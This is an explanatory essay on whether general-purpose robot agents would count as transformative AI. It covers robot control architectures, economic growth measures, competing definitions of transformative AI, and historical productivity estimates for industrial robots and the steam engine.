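# Would general-purpose robots be transformative, and what should "transformative" mean in forecasts?

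## What is a general-purpose robot agent, and how is economic change measured?

A general-purpose robot agent is a robot that people can assign to many physical tasks in unfamiliar places without an engineer rebuilding or reprogramming it for each one. Very few robots in use today come close to this. Most are narrow robots, which do one task or a small family of tasks in a known setting, such as welding car bodies, stacking pallets or carrying shelves across a warehouse. In the past few years engineers have begun to combine many such skills in one machine, and economists and AI forecasters disagree widely about what would happen if they succeed. Some expect economic output to grow many times faster than it ever has, while others expect an effect more like that of the electric motor, which took decades to change how factories worked. Much of the disagreement is about whether such robots would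 be "transformative", meaning that their effects would exceed some threshold of size, and different authors set that threshold at very different levels.

### A welding arm and a cluttered room

A person teaches a welding arm on a car line its task. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes the usual procedure. A trained worker switches the arm to manual mode and uses a portable control device called a teach pendant to take it through the task, and the arm then repeats the motion. OSHA notes that the arm's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, but a change in either can disrupt them. The factory therefore makes the task easier by using clamps and conveyors to present every part in the same position.

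*Industrial robots*, a page from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), includes the word "multipurpose" in its definition. The word means only that people can adapt the arm to another application by physically altering it, for instance by replacing its welding torch with a gripper. Somebody then has to program the new job. A multipurpose arm is therefore not necessarily general-purpose, and it can remain a narrow robot for as long as it is in use.

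The instruction "clear this room" doesn't tell a robot which objects to move, where to put them or what order to work in. A mug belongs in the kitchen and a sock in the laundry, while a half-finished jigsaw should probably stay where it is. The next room will be different. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model can make a humanoid walk, crouch, stretch and handle objects to clean up a cluttered room. In *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025), researchers at the company Physical Intelligence took their robots into three real homes that were absent from the training data, where the robots put items in drawers, laundry in baskets and dishes in sinks. Roboticists call this transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that the robot did not meet in training. Without it, even a robot with a thousand skills can only repeat rehearsed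 routines. Both examples come from developers describing their own systems, and such demonstrations show that a robot can complete a task but not how often it will succeed.

### Perception, planning and control

In his MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake (2020) analyzes the task of moving a plate from a cluttered sink to a dishwasher. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a usable description of the scene, covering both geometry (where the plate is and what stands in the way) and meaning (that it is a plate and that a hand could lift it by the rim). Planning is choosing what to do and in what order. It ranges from ordering the steps of a whole task, such as opening the fridge before reaching for the milk, to finding the path that an arm with seven joints should follow into a drawer.

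Low-level control turns the chosen motion into motor commands many times a second and corrects for slips and knocks as they happen. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's own account of its humanoid, the layer that handles balance and contact runs 1,000 times a second. Tedrake's example of putting a plate in a rack shows why this level is harder than it looks. A person loosens her grip, lets the plate touch one side of the slot and lets it turn into place, so the plate ends up in the right position even though she didn't line it up exactly.

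In teleoperation, a person controls some or all of a robot's actions from a distance, watching through its cameras and steering its limbs. Because the person does the perceiving and planning, a video of a teleoperated robot folding shirts is evidence of what its hands can do, but not of whether it could do the task on its own. Researchers also use teleoperation to record the demonstrations that robots learn from.

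### Two ways of joining skills

Bundling means joining many separate skills in one agent, and engineers go about it in two ways. In a composed agent, a planner, these days usually a language model, calls separate skill modules or controllers. In a single-policy agent, one trained network performs all the tasks. (A policy, in robotics, is whatever maps the robot's sensor readings to its next action.)

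*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) presented an early composed agent, which combined a language model with a mobile robot that had an arm and a library of learned skills. A language model can reasonably describe how to clean up a spill, but it may include steps that the robot cannot carry out in its kitchen. Each skill therefore had a value function, which estimated how well the skill would work from the robot's current state. The system then chose steps that were both relevant to the instruction and feasible at that moment.

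*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a more recent version of the same arrangement. Developers register a robot's abilities as tools that the planner can call, such as navigation functions and networks that control the arms. The planner follows live video, calls a tool, checks whether the step has worked, then retries it or moves on to the next. In one demonstration it directed Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a popcorn snack. Checking progress is a weakness of this design. When the developers divided tasks into five stages of completion, the planner assigned video frames to the right stage 57.4% of the time.

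Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *$\pi_{0.7}$*, took the single-policy route, also at Physical Intelligence. Their agent is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motions. It has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At each step the network receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt such as "clean up the kitchen". The larger part of the network, which began as a general model of images and text, interprets the scene. A smaller part, the "action expert", produces a short run of movements. The robot carries out some of that run, takes new images and repeats the cycle. The network contains no separate module for dishes or for shirts. In training, the researchers look for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

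$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Training aims to make the recorded actions $a$ over the next $H$ steps as probable as possible, given the recent observations $o$ and the prompt $C$. The recordings include clumsy and failed attempts, and plain imitation would average these with the good ones. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is deployed, the prompt specifies a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes.

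The two designs overlap. $\pi_{0.7}$ can take step-by-step instructions from a second network of the same architecture and pictures of the intended result from an image generator. The planner that Hansen and Xu describe may leave all the movement to a VLA that has many skills of its own. Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system, though it has three layers that run at different speeds. A workable way to tell the designs apart is by how an engineer adds a skill. In a composed agent, she writes or trains a new module and makes it available to the planner, while in a single policy she adds examples to the training data, which may make the robot better or worse at everything else it does.

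Speed is one reason to divide the labour between a language model and a separate controller. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimated that driving a legged robot's joints in real time would take roughly 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested produced one every few seconds. Those models mostly failed at driving the joints themselves, but did much better when they supervised a controller that already handled the physics. A slow model can more easily control an arm bolted to a table, because the arm does not fall over while the model computes. By October 2026, Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, described a general-purpose language model that had used a cheap arm and brushes to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with very good results after five iterations.

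### Output, productivity and the workers' share

Economists care about general-purpose robots because they would change which resources are scarce. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes land as the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution, because the population could grow but the supply of land was fixed. Industry then made machines and factories reproducible, and labour became the scarce input. Wages rose with its scarcity, and living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Robots that could replace workers would make labour reproducible too, since factories could build more of them. Land, raw materials and perhaps energy would then limit production.

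Three statistics recur in arguments about how large that change would be. The first is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all finished goods and services a country produces in a year. "Growth" nearly always means growth in real GDP, which leaves out the effect of rising prices. GDP misses most unpaid work, so a family adds nothing to it by tidying its own living room but adds the cleaner's fee if it pays someone else to do it.

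Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. Nobody observes it directly. Economists calculate how much growth the extra workers and machines can account for and assign the remainder to TFP:

$$g_{TFP} = g_{output} - \alpha\, g_{capital} - (1-\alpha)\, g_{labour}$$

Each $g$ is a growth rate and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose that share is 40%, and in one year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 for TFP. Economists usually interpret that remainder as technical progress. Robots complicate this interpretation because they count as capital, so an economy could in principle grow very fast by adding robots while its measured TFP hardly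 changed.

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. It can fall even while output grows rapidly. Korinek reports scenarios, which he modelled with Donghyun Suh, in which AI comes to do everything that workers do, output grows more than tenfold within twenty years, and wages collapse. The scenarios are not predictions, but they are a reason not to treat a claim about GDP as a claim about pay.

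### Doubling time

Annual percentages are hard to picture, and doubling times are easier. An economy of size $Y$ that grows at a rate $g$ each year reaches $Y(1+g)^T$ after $T$ years. Set that equal to $2Y$, solve for $T$, and the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $g$ is the growth rate as a decimal, so 2% is 0.02. At 2% growth, the doubling time is 0.6931 divided by 0.0198, or 35 years.

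| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 1.22 |
| 3.5% | 20.1 years | 1.41 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.63 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Rich countries typically grow by about 2% a year, and the world economy has grown by about 3.5% a year in recent decades. Forecasters commonly reserve the term "explosive growth" for 30% a year or more. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well in the top rows, but gives times that are too short in the bottom rows: 2.3 years for 30% growth and 0.7 for 100%. The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If an economy grows by 30% in one year and then returns to 2%, its next doubling is still decades away.

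### Capability, deployment and effect

Forecasts about robots often merge three questions: what robots can do, how widely people use them, and what changes as a result. Physical Intelligence's tests in three unfamiliar homes provide evidence about what robots can do, whether or not the company ever sells one.

Deployment can be measured by counting robots. IFR put the world's working stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% on the year, with more than 600,000 new installations. At that rate the stock would double in about eight years, and since most of these robots are narrow, it could do so without any robot gaining a new skill. Robots could also gain skills without their number growing. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) considers what would happen if language models became competent at operating any robot with an internet connection. Existing robots could then gain new abilities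 through a software update, and AI would spread among them much faster than the number of robots grew. Language models still control a given robot less well than a dedicated system does.

Robots could be skilful and sell widely yet have little measurable effect on economic growth. If they took over a task that makes up 1% of an economy's costs and did it at half the price, the saving would be a one-off gain of about 0.5% of output. Spread over ten years of adoption, that would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, too little to detect in the statistics. A forecast of "general-purpose robots by 2035" might refer to a laboratory demonstration, ten million sales or a visible break in GDP growth, so two people who disagree about the date may be forecasting different events.

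The question about general-purpose robots is therefore conditional. If engineers can combine enough skills in one agent for it to do most physical work, would people build and use such agents in significant numbers? Would output, productivity and the labour share then change enough to meet a threshold for "transformative" that the forecaster set in advance?

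## What have people meant by "transformative AI"?

Most definitions of transformative AI are based on a comparison with a past economic revolution, the amount of human work machines could take over, or a rate of economic growth. A fleet of driverless trucks and harvesters might meet one of these standards and fall far short of another. The definitions were also written for different purposes, including choosing what to fund, surveying researchers and giving economists a scenario to study.

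### A transition like the Industrial Revolution

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he judged the importance of such a cause by asking whether a new development could compare with the most significant ones in history. He therefore defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

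Karnofsky acknowledged that this left a great deal to judgement, and he added a more detailed definition. An AI technology meets it by fitting at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, which people eventually credit as the most significant driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems that could perform the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or over 50% of total world wages, or both. They would have to work "unaided" and cost about as much as employing people.
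- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology that is itself centred on AI, once it is advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. If AI systems could do half the world's jobs but every government banned them, they would meet the detailed definition's condition about jobs without causing a transition.

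He also wanted a term less restrictive than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. His term did not require generality or robots. AI that was excellent at generating hypotheses and designing experiments, but poor at nearly everything else, might still speed up science enough to count.

Many readers took the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to mean something smaller than Karnofsky intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first Industrial Revolution than with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or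 the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. A technology as important as electricity could fall short of that standard. Muehlhauser also noted that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full effect to have arrived by the date in its forecasts. It might only be more or less "locked in" by then, which makes it hard to say exactly when the threshold is passed.

Karnofsky put no time limit on the transition, but later authors have described it as fast. In a 2024 draft research agenda, Korinek and his fellow economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal credited Karnofsky with the idea of a transition much faster than the earlier revolutions, although his definition doesn't include this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) also describes change comparable to the Industrial Revolution but far greater in speed and scope. In July 2026 the same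 three economists helped to organise a public statement on AI and the economy. Its backers included 15 Nobel laureates, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). The statement, which Forbes (2026) reproduced, warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

Speed makes a large difference to what the comparison demands. If living standards were to rise twentyfold again, this time within $T$ years, they would have to grow each year at the rate

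$$g = 20^{1/T} - 1$$

The rise works out to 1.5% a year if it takes 200 years, 6.2% if it takes 50, and 35% if it takes ten. The slowest of these would look like ordinary growth, so "transition" presumably has to mean a break with the existing trend. Karnofsky did not specify how sharp the break should be.

### Breadth, extremity and irreversibility

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that defining transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution was ambiguous, and that other definitions were more so. They quote Dafoe, who referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what counts as radical. They also quote Horowitz, who meant AI that goes beyond a narrow task but stops short of superintelligence, which leaves an enormous range. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted researchers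 and policymakers to be able to say how large a change they meant.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone began with irreversibility. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and trying to get rid of it would probably kill a great many people. But people can also become locked into fairly trivial things, such as the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and which many now consider a poor arrangement of keys. The two researchers therefore added two dimensions, breadth (how many aspects of life change) and extremity (how large the changes are for their time).

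Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI could cause practically irreversible change mainly in one domain or sector, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. "Transformative AI", the middle level, could cause irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. Their historical examples are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and they would expect a pervasive rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI would do all this and also either radically change the measures of human progress and well-being or reverse social trends that had seemed irreversible. Only the radical level corresponds to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so AI that they would simply call "transformative" could fall well below Karnofsky's threshold.

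Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define AI at every level by its potential to cause the change, because nobody can be certain of the effects in advance, so an unused technology could qualify. They also allow that "many separate 'services'" might reach the radical level by together performing most economically relevant tasks, even if none of them had human-level intelligence. History gives this some support. They found no consensus that any one technology had ever caused change on that scale, since past revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with social conditions.

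### Half of all work

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people attending three AI conferences in 2018 and needed a definition that was easier to use in a questionnaire than a comparison with the eighteenth century. It defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50% or more of "economically useful work". It explicitly included narrow systems and cited Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems cover the work between them. A robot that sorts parcels and a robot that picks lettuce can therefore both count towards the 50%, even though neither could do the other's job.

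The survey questions did not quite match the definition, and respondents never saw the term "transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked them when it would be feasible for AI systems, collectively, to do a given percentage of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical person. These were all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay, so a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Feasibility also does not guarantee replacement, since a farm may keep its pickers for years after an adequate picking robot exists, because the robot costs too much or the owner has no money to buy it. The survey also asked about single systems that were "broadly capable", but only at 90% and 99% of tasks, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not expect a system that broad to be able to do only half of them.

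Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also chose half but weighted jobs by pay. He described the idea in a 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). A machine passes his "economic Turing test" for a role if an employer takes it on under contract for a month or three months and then decides to hire it, without knowing that it is a machine. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, which compared machines with people. Mann applies the test to a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. He considers AI transformative once an agent can pass for about 50% of "money-weighted jobs".

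Mann credited the test to someone else and attached little importance to the exact percentage. He considers "AGI" a loaded term and preferred "transformative AI" because it focuses on whether AI is objectively transforming society. Yet an agent could pass the test before society had changed much. Mann expected this delay, since he called institutions "sticky" and slow to change, and he treated a pass as the start of a new era.

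The test is hard to apply to robots. Software can work in customer service for three months without revealing that it isn't a person, but nobody will mistake a wheeled machine with two arms for a human warehouse worker. To include physical jobs, the test has to allow employers to know that the worker is a robot, and depend only on whether, after a trial, they would choose it over a person at the going wage. That seems a fair adaptation, though Mann did not discuss it.

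Whether robots count as transformative can depend on how people measure "half of all work". Suppose an economy has 60 farm hands who earn $10,000 a year each and 40 engineers who earn $30,000, and that farming involves 30 tasks and engineering another 70. Robots that took over all the farm work would be doing 60% of the jobs, 33% of the work by pay and 30% of the tasks. If this economy were the whole world in 2016, they would meet Karnofsky's description about jobs, because a majority of jobs is enough. They would fail Mann's test and fall short of the survey's threshold of half of all tasks.

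The date of the basket matters too. In their 2024 draft, Korinek and his co-authors pointed out that the set of human tasks changes as machines take some over. Machines have probably already automated more than 80% of what people did in 1800, and people now do other things. Someone who measures automation against today's tasks, and updates the list every year, might never see the share reach half. Karnofsky avoided this by fixing his basket at 2016. But a fixed basket slowly goes out of date. Machines could eventually become able to do most of the work of 2016 while people earned their living from work that did not exist then.

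### Thresholds for growth

Economists have mostly preferred thresholds in the statistics they already use. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages. The paper suggests that this might happen through new goods and production processes, through new kinds of economic organisation, or because AI makes some inputs, especially cognitive labour, much more abundant.

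The definition is ambiguous. If TFP has been growing by 1% a year, an increase *to* 3 to 5 times the average means growth of 3% to 5%, while an increase *by* 3 to 5 times the average means 4% to 6%. The first reading seems more natural. "At least 3 to 5" also gives two minimums. The definition doesn't specify which country's average to use or how long the faster growth has to last, though one exceptional year after a recession presumably shouldn't count.

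Tom Davidson's threshold is much higher. In a report for Open Philanthropy on whether advanced AI could drive explosive growth, he defined such growth as world output growing by 30% a year or more. In 2024, Korinek and his co-authors listed the same figure as one proposed marker of transformative AI, and put it at roughly ten times the average growth rate of the industrial era.

The two thresholds can be compared by rearranging the usual formula for TFP. If capital grows as fast as output, then

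$$g_{output} = g_{labour} + \frac{g_{TFP}}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is again capital's share of income. With $\alpha$ at 40% and labour growing by 1% a year, TFP growth of 3% to 5% corresponds to output growth of about 6% to 9%. Output growth of 30% would require TFP growth of 17.4%. An economy could thus be transformed by the research agenda's standard and still be growing at less than a third of Davidson's rate. The reverse is possible as well, because growth that comes from adding robots barely registers in TFP.

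The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, have also described transformative AI without mentioning growth. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they recount how they briefed the speakers at a conference in September 2025. One description they offered was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It refers to millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times faster. The speakers were to assume that such a technology existed and work out what it would mean for their own fields. This approach is sensible for a conference, because a speaker who assumes rapid growth at the outset can't then investigate whether AI would produce it. But the description covers only cognitive abilities, so a world with no capable robots could satisfy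 it.

### What each definition requires

The table sorts the main definitions by whether they set a threshold for capability (what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them) or for impact (what has changed in the economy or society). It also shows whether each definition depends on physical work, general systems, actual adoption or irreversible change.

| Definition | Threshold | Physical work | General systems | Actual adoption | Irreversible change |
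|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: rough definition | Impact | No | No | Yes, eventually | Not stated |
| Karnofsky: AI scientists | Mixed | Depends on the research | No | Yes, of the resulting technology | Not stated |
| Karnofsky: half of jobs or wages | Capability | Probably for jobs, less clearly for wages | No | No | No |
| Karnofsky: AI-centred technology | Impact | No | No | In most cases | Not stated |
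| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: narrow level | Potential impact | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: middle and radical levels | Potential impact | No | No, but broad effects | No | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues: half of useful work | Impact in the definition, capability in the survey | Depends on how work is counted | No | In the definition only | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: TFP growth | Impact | No | No | Yes | No |
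| Davidson: 30% output growth | Impact | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mann: half of jobs by pay | Capability | Depends on the basket | Unclear | Trial contracts only | No |

None of these definitions clearly requires a general system. Mann's comes closest because it refers to "the agent" passing for half of jobs, but that could mean one system or a whole class of them. Whether a definition requires physical work depends mostly on whether it counts jobs or wages. Most jobs in the world involve using the hands, so AI that could do a majority of them would probably need capable robots. Desk jobs tend to pay better, so software alone might come much closer to doing the work that earns half of all wages.

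It is harder to say whether Karnofsky's AI scientists would need robots. They have to do everything human scientists do, unaided. That requires no physical work in mathematics, but a chemist has to prepare samples and repair the apparatus. On a strict reading, an AI that relied on people for laboratory work would not be unaided, so the definition would require robots for most experimental science.

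Some definitions combine capability and impact. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, describes a project in which he and his colleagues define levels of AI capability by how they transform the economy. Their account depends on how skilled individual agents are and how well they coordinate, and it predicts that the effects will probably appear in wages before employment. Karnofsky similarly set his threshold at half of all jobs because he expected that much capability to be enough for a major economic transformation. Such thresholds can be checked earlier than GDP can, by testing the machines. But they depend on a theory of how capability turns into economic change, and if the theory is wrong, AI could pass the threshold without the expected transformation.

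### Robots take over farming, driving and warehouses

Suppose that narrow robots take over nearly all warehouse work, farm work and driving worldwide. The robots cost less than the workers they replace, and those workers find other jobs. Nothing else changes, so scientists, nurses, builders and office staff work as they did before.

The robots clearly fail Davidson's standard. Suppose the three activities account for 12% of the world economy's costs. If the robots cut those costs in half, the one-time saving would be worth about 6% of output. Even if the robots cost nothing and all arrived in a single year, the freed resources would add only about 14% to output. With ordinary world growth of 3.5%, the total would still be far below 30%, and growth would return to normal the following year.

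Whether the robots meet the TFP threshold depends on how quickly people adopt them. A 6% gain spread over ten years adds 0.6 percentage points a year. If TFP was growing by 1% a year before, it now grows by 1.6%, well short of three times the old rate. If adoption takes three years, the robots add 2 points a year, so TFP grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 1% again. Anyone applying the definition by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have to decide whether three years is long enough, and whether growth must reach three times the average or five.

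Under the definitions that count work, the robots could qualify despite being narrow, but farming, driving and warehousing may not involve enough work. Farming employs roughly a quarter of the world's workers, and driving and warehousing add considerably fewer, so the total is probably below half of all jobs. The share of total pay is lower still, since farm work is badly paid in most countries. The share of distinct tasks, the measure used in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, would probably be small. However, Karnofsky and Gruetzemacher's team both refer to AI systems in the plural, so the robots' share should arguably be added to whatever office work software can already do, which might push the total past half.

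Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level is the easiest to reach. Farming and freight are both sectors, so the remaining question is whether people could reverse the change. They probably could in the first few years, because former drivers would still know how to drive and the old trucks would still be around. It would be much harder a generation later, when farms were laid out for machines and few people had ever worked a harvest. The robots could count as narrowly transformative before then, since the definition only requires the potential for irreversible change.

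The middle level is harder to judge. Everyone eats, and nearly everything people buy has passed through a warehouse and a truck. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also include the internal combustion engine among their examples, and much of its direct effect was on farming and transport. But the engine also changed where people lived, how armies fought and what cities looked like. If cheap driverless transport did the same, there would be a good case for placing the robots at the middle level. But the case as described assumes that nothing else changes, so on a strict reading the robots fall short. In reality, such side effects would be hard to prevent, and a forecaster who expects many of them could reasonably call the robots transformative.

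The robots do no science, so they don't fit Karnofsky's description of AI scientists. Whether they meet his rough definition, or count as an AI-centred technology that drives a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution, depends on the size of the change. By the measures that Muehlhauser charted, they would have to matter much more than either world war. A one-off gain of 6% in output would fall far short. The best argument that they would qualify is about people more than output. The movement of workers off the land was one of the central changes of industrialisation, and in a country where most people still farm, these robots would complete it within a few years. Such a country might well experience something comparable to the Industrial Revolution while average output worldwide rose only modestly.

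## Which measure should decide whether automation is transformative?

The right measure depends on its purpose. To judge whether robots have transformed an economy, the best test is how far total output has risen above its earlier trend, provided the forecaster says in advance how big the gap must be. As a warning, that test could come too late, because people could lose their say over how a society uses its robots before growth picks up. Counting robots and checking whether people could still manage without them would give earlier notice. Economists have already estimated the effects of several older technologies, so it makes sense to try the measures on those cases first.

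### Industrial robots and the steam engine

The best-known estimate of robots' effect on productivity comes from Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*. They used data on robot adoption by industry in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to test whether productivity rose faster in the industries that added more robots. A simple comparison could mislead, because rising productivity may give an industry the money to buy robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore looked for features that made an industry suitable for robots before it had many. One was the share of working hours in each US industry in 1980 that went to occupations, such as welding, that robots could later take over. Robots adopted after 1980 could not have affected that share.

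Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Over the 14 years they studied, this raised labour productivity by about 5%. They also found higher total factor productivity (TFP) and lower prices.

They compared this with the steam engine, using figures from Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, which add together stationary engines, railways and steamships:

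| Period | Steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam added an average of about 0.34 percentage points a year to growth from 1850 to 1910, its best six decades. By these figures, the welding and painting robots of the 1990s added as much each year.

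This is partly because steam spread slowly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but it burned 12.5 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, and many mills found a water wheel cheaper. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. High-pressure engines cut coal use to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Crafts estimates that Watt's invention took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity, compared with about 40 years for electricity in the United States.

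The two estimates measure slightly different things. Graetz and Michaels tried to estimate how much lower productivity would have been without the extra robots. Crafts added the growth from giving each worker more steam equipment to the savings from steam getting cheaper and better. He warned that this doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued for leaving out the extra equipment for that reason, which reduces steam's contribution to 0.21 points a year in 1850–70 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. Crafts also did not try to measure spillovers, such as the benefits to manufacturers of gathering in larger towns, and he thought these might have been considerable after 1850.

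The total also depends on what one counts as part of the technology. In a working-paper version of the same study, Crafts (2003) left out steamships and estimated 0.21 points for 1870–1910. Including them raised the figure by half. Anyone who measures the contribution of "robots" in 2040 will likewise have to decide whether to count driverless trucks and the software that plans their routes.

### Later estimates, and the effect on workers

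Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (*Robots at Work?*, 2021) reran the analysis and found that the results depended heavily on which industries it included. Graetz and Michaels had used 14. Four of these (farming, construction, utilities, and education and research) had almost no robots and gained an average of 0.03 robots per million hours worked, compared with 1.8 in manufacturing and mining. The original study also ranked industries by how many robots they had added and used the rank instead of the number, so a tiny difference between farming and construction could count as much as a large difference between two manufacturing industries.

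When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only manufacturing and mining, the estimated effect on labour productivity in those industries fell by half, and the effect on wages went from positive to negative. For the economy as a whole, they calculated that productivity in 2007 would have been about 3.5% lower without the increase in robots. That is 0.25 points a year, about 30% below the figure for steam. Another of their estimates, which controls for more differences between industries, implies 4.4%. *Robots at work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2024), the published version, again reports the halved productivity effect and the reversal for wages.

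The revision seems well founded, since it is hard to learn what robots do from industries that have hardly any. It also shows that the data contain almost nothing about farms and building sites, which are among the places where general robots would make the most difference.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied how robots affected workers in the United States. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, and measured how exposed each zone was to robots. A zone was highly exposed if many of its people worked in industries where robots were spreading fast. To separate advances in robotics from how well American companies were doing, they used the pace of adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. They also checked that the exposed zones had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990.

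Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added roughly one robot for every thousand workers. In an average zone, this lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. The national declines were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because cheaper goods and higher profits benefited people elsewhere. Each robot reduced employment by about 3.3 jobs overall. These robots rivalled steam in the productivity figures, but their effect on jobs and pay was modest nationally, though noticeable in the places that made cars.

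### Thresholds that the Industrial Revolution would fail

Historians once thought that British productivity surged in the early nineteenth century, but more recent estimates are much lower. The growth rates that Crafts reports, in percent a year, are:

| Period | Growth of British GDP | Growth of TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| 1831–1873 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| 1873–1899 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
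| 1899–1913 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

Tom Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is more than 12 times the highest GDP growth figure here. The Industrial Revolution fell far short of it, but Davidson was asking whether AI could cause much faster growth. A forecaster who treats "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" and "30% growth" as the same event is mistaken, and people who expect the same future could disagree about whether it would be transformative because they are using different thresholds.

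The TFP threshold requires growth of at least 3 to 5 times the historical average, so whether Britain passes depends on the baseline and the data. If the baseline is the zero growth of 1760–80, any positive growth is infinitely many times higher, and Britain passes. If it is the 0.30% of 1780–1831, Britain reaches 2.5 times the average in the next period and narrowly fails. On older estimates, TFP growth rose from 0.2% before 1800 to 1.3% in 1800–30, a 6.5-fold increase that passes comfortably. Scholars changed that result by revising the data more than 150 years after the event.

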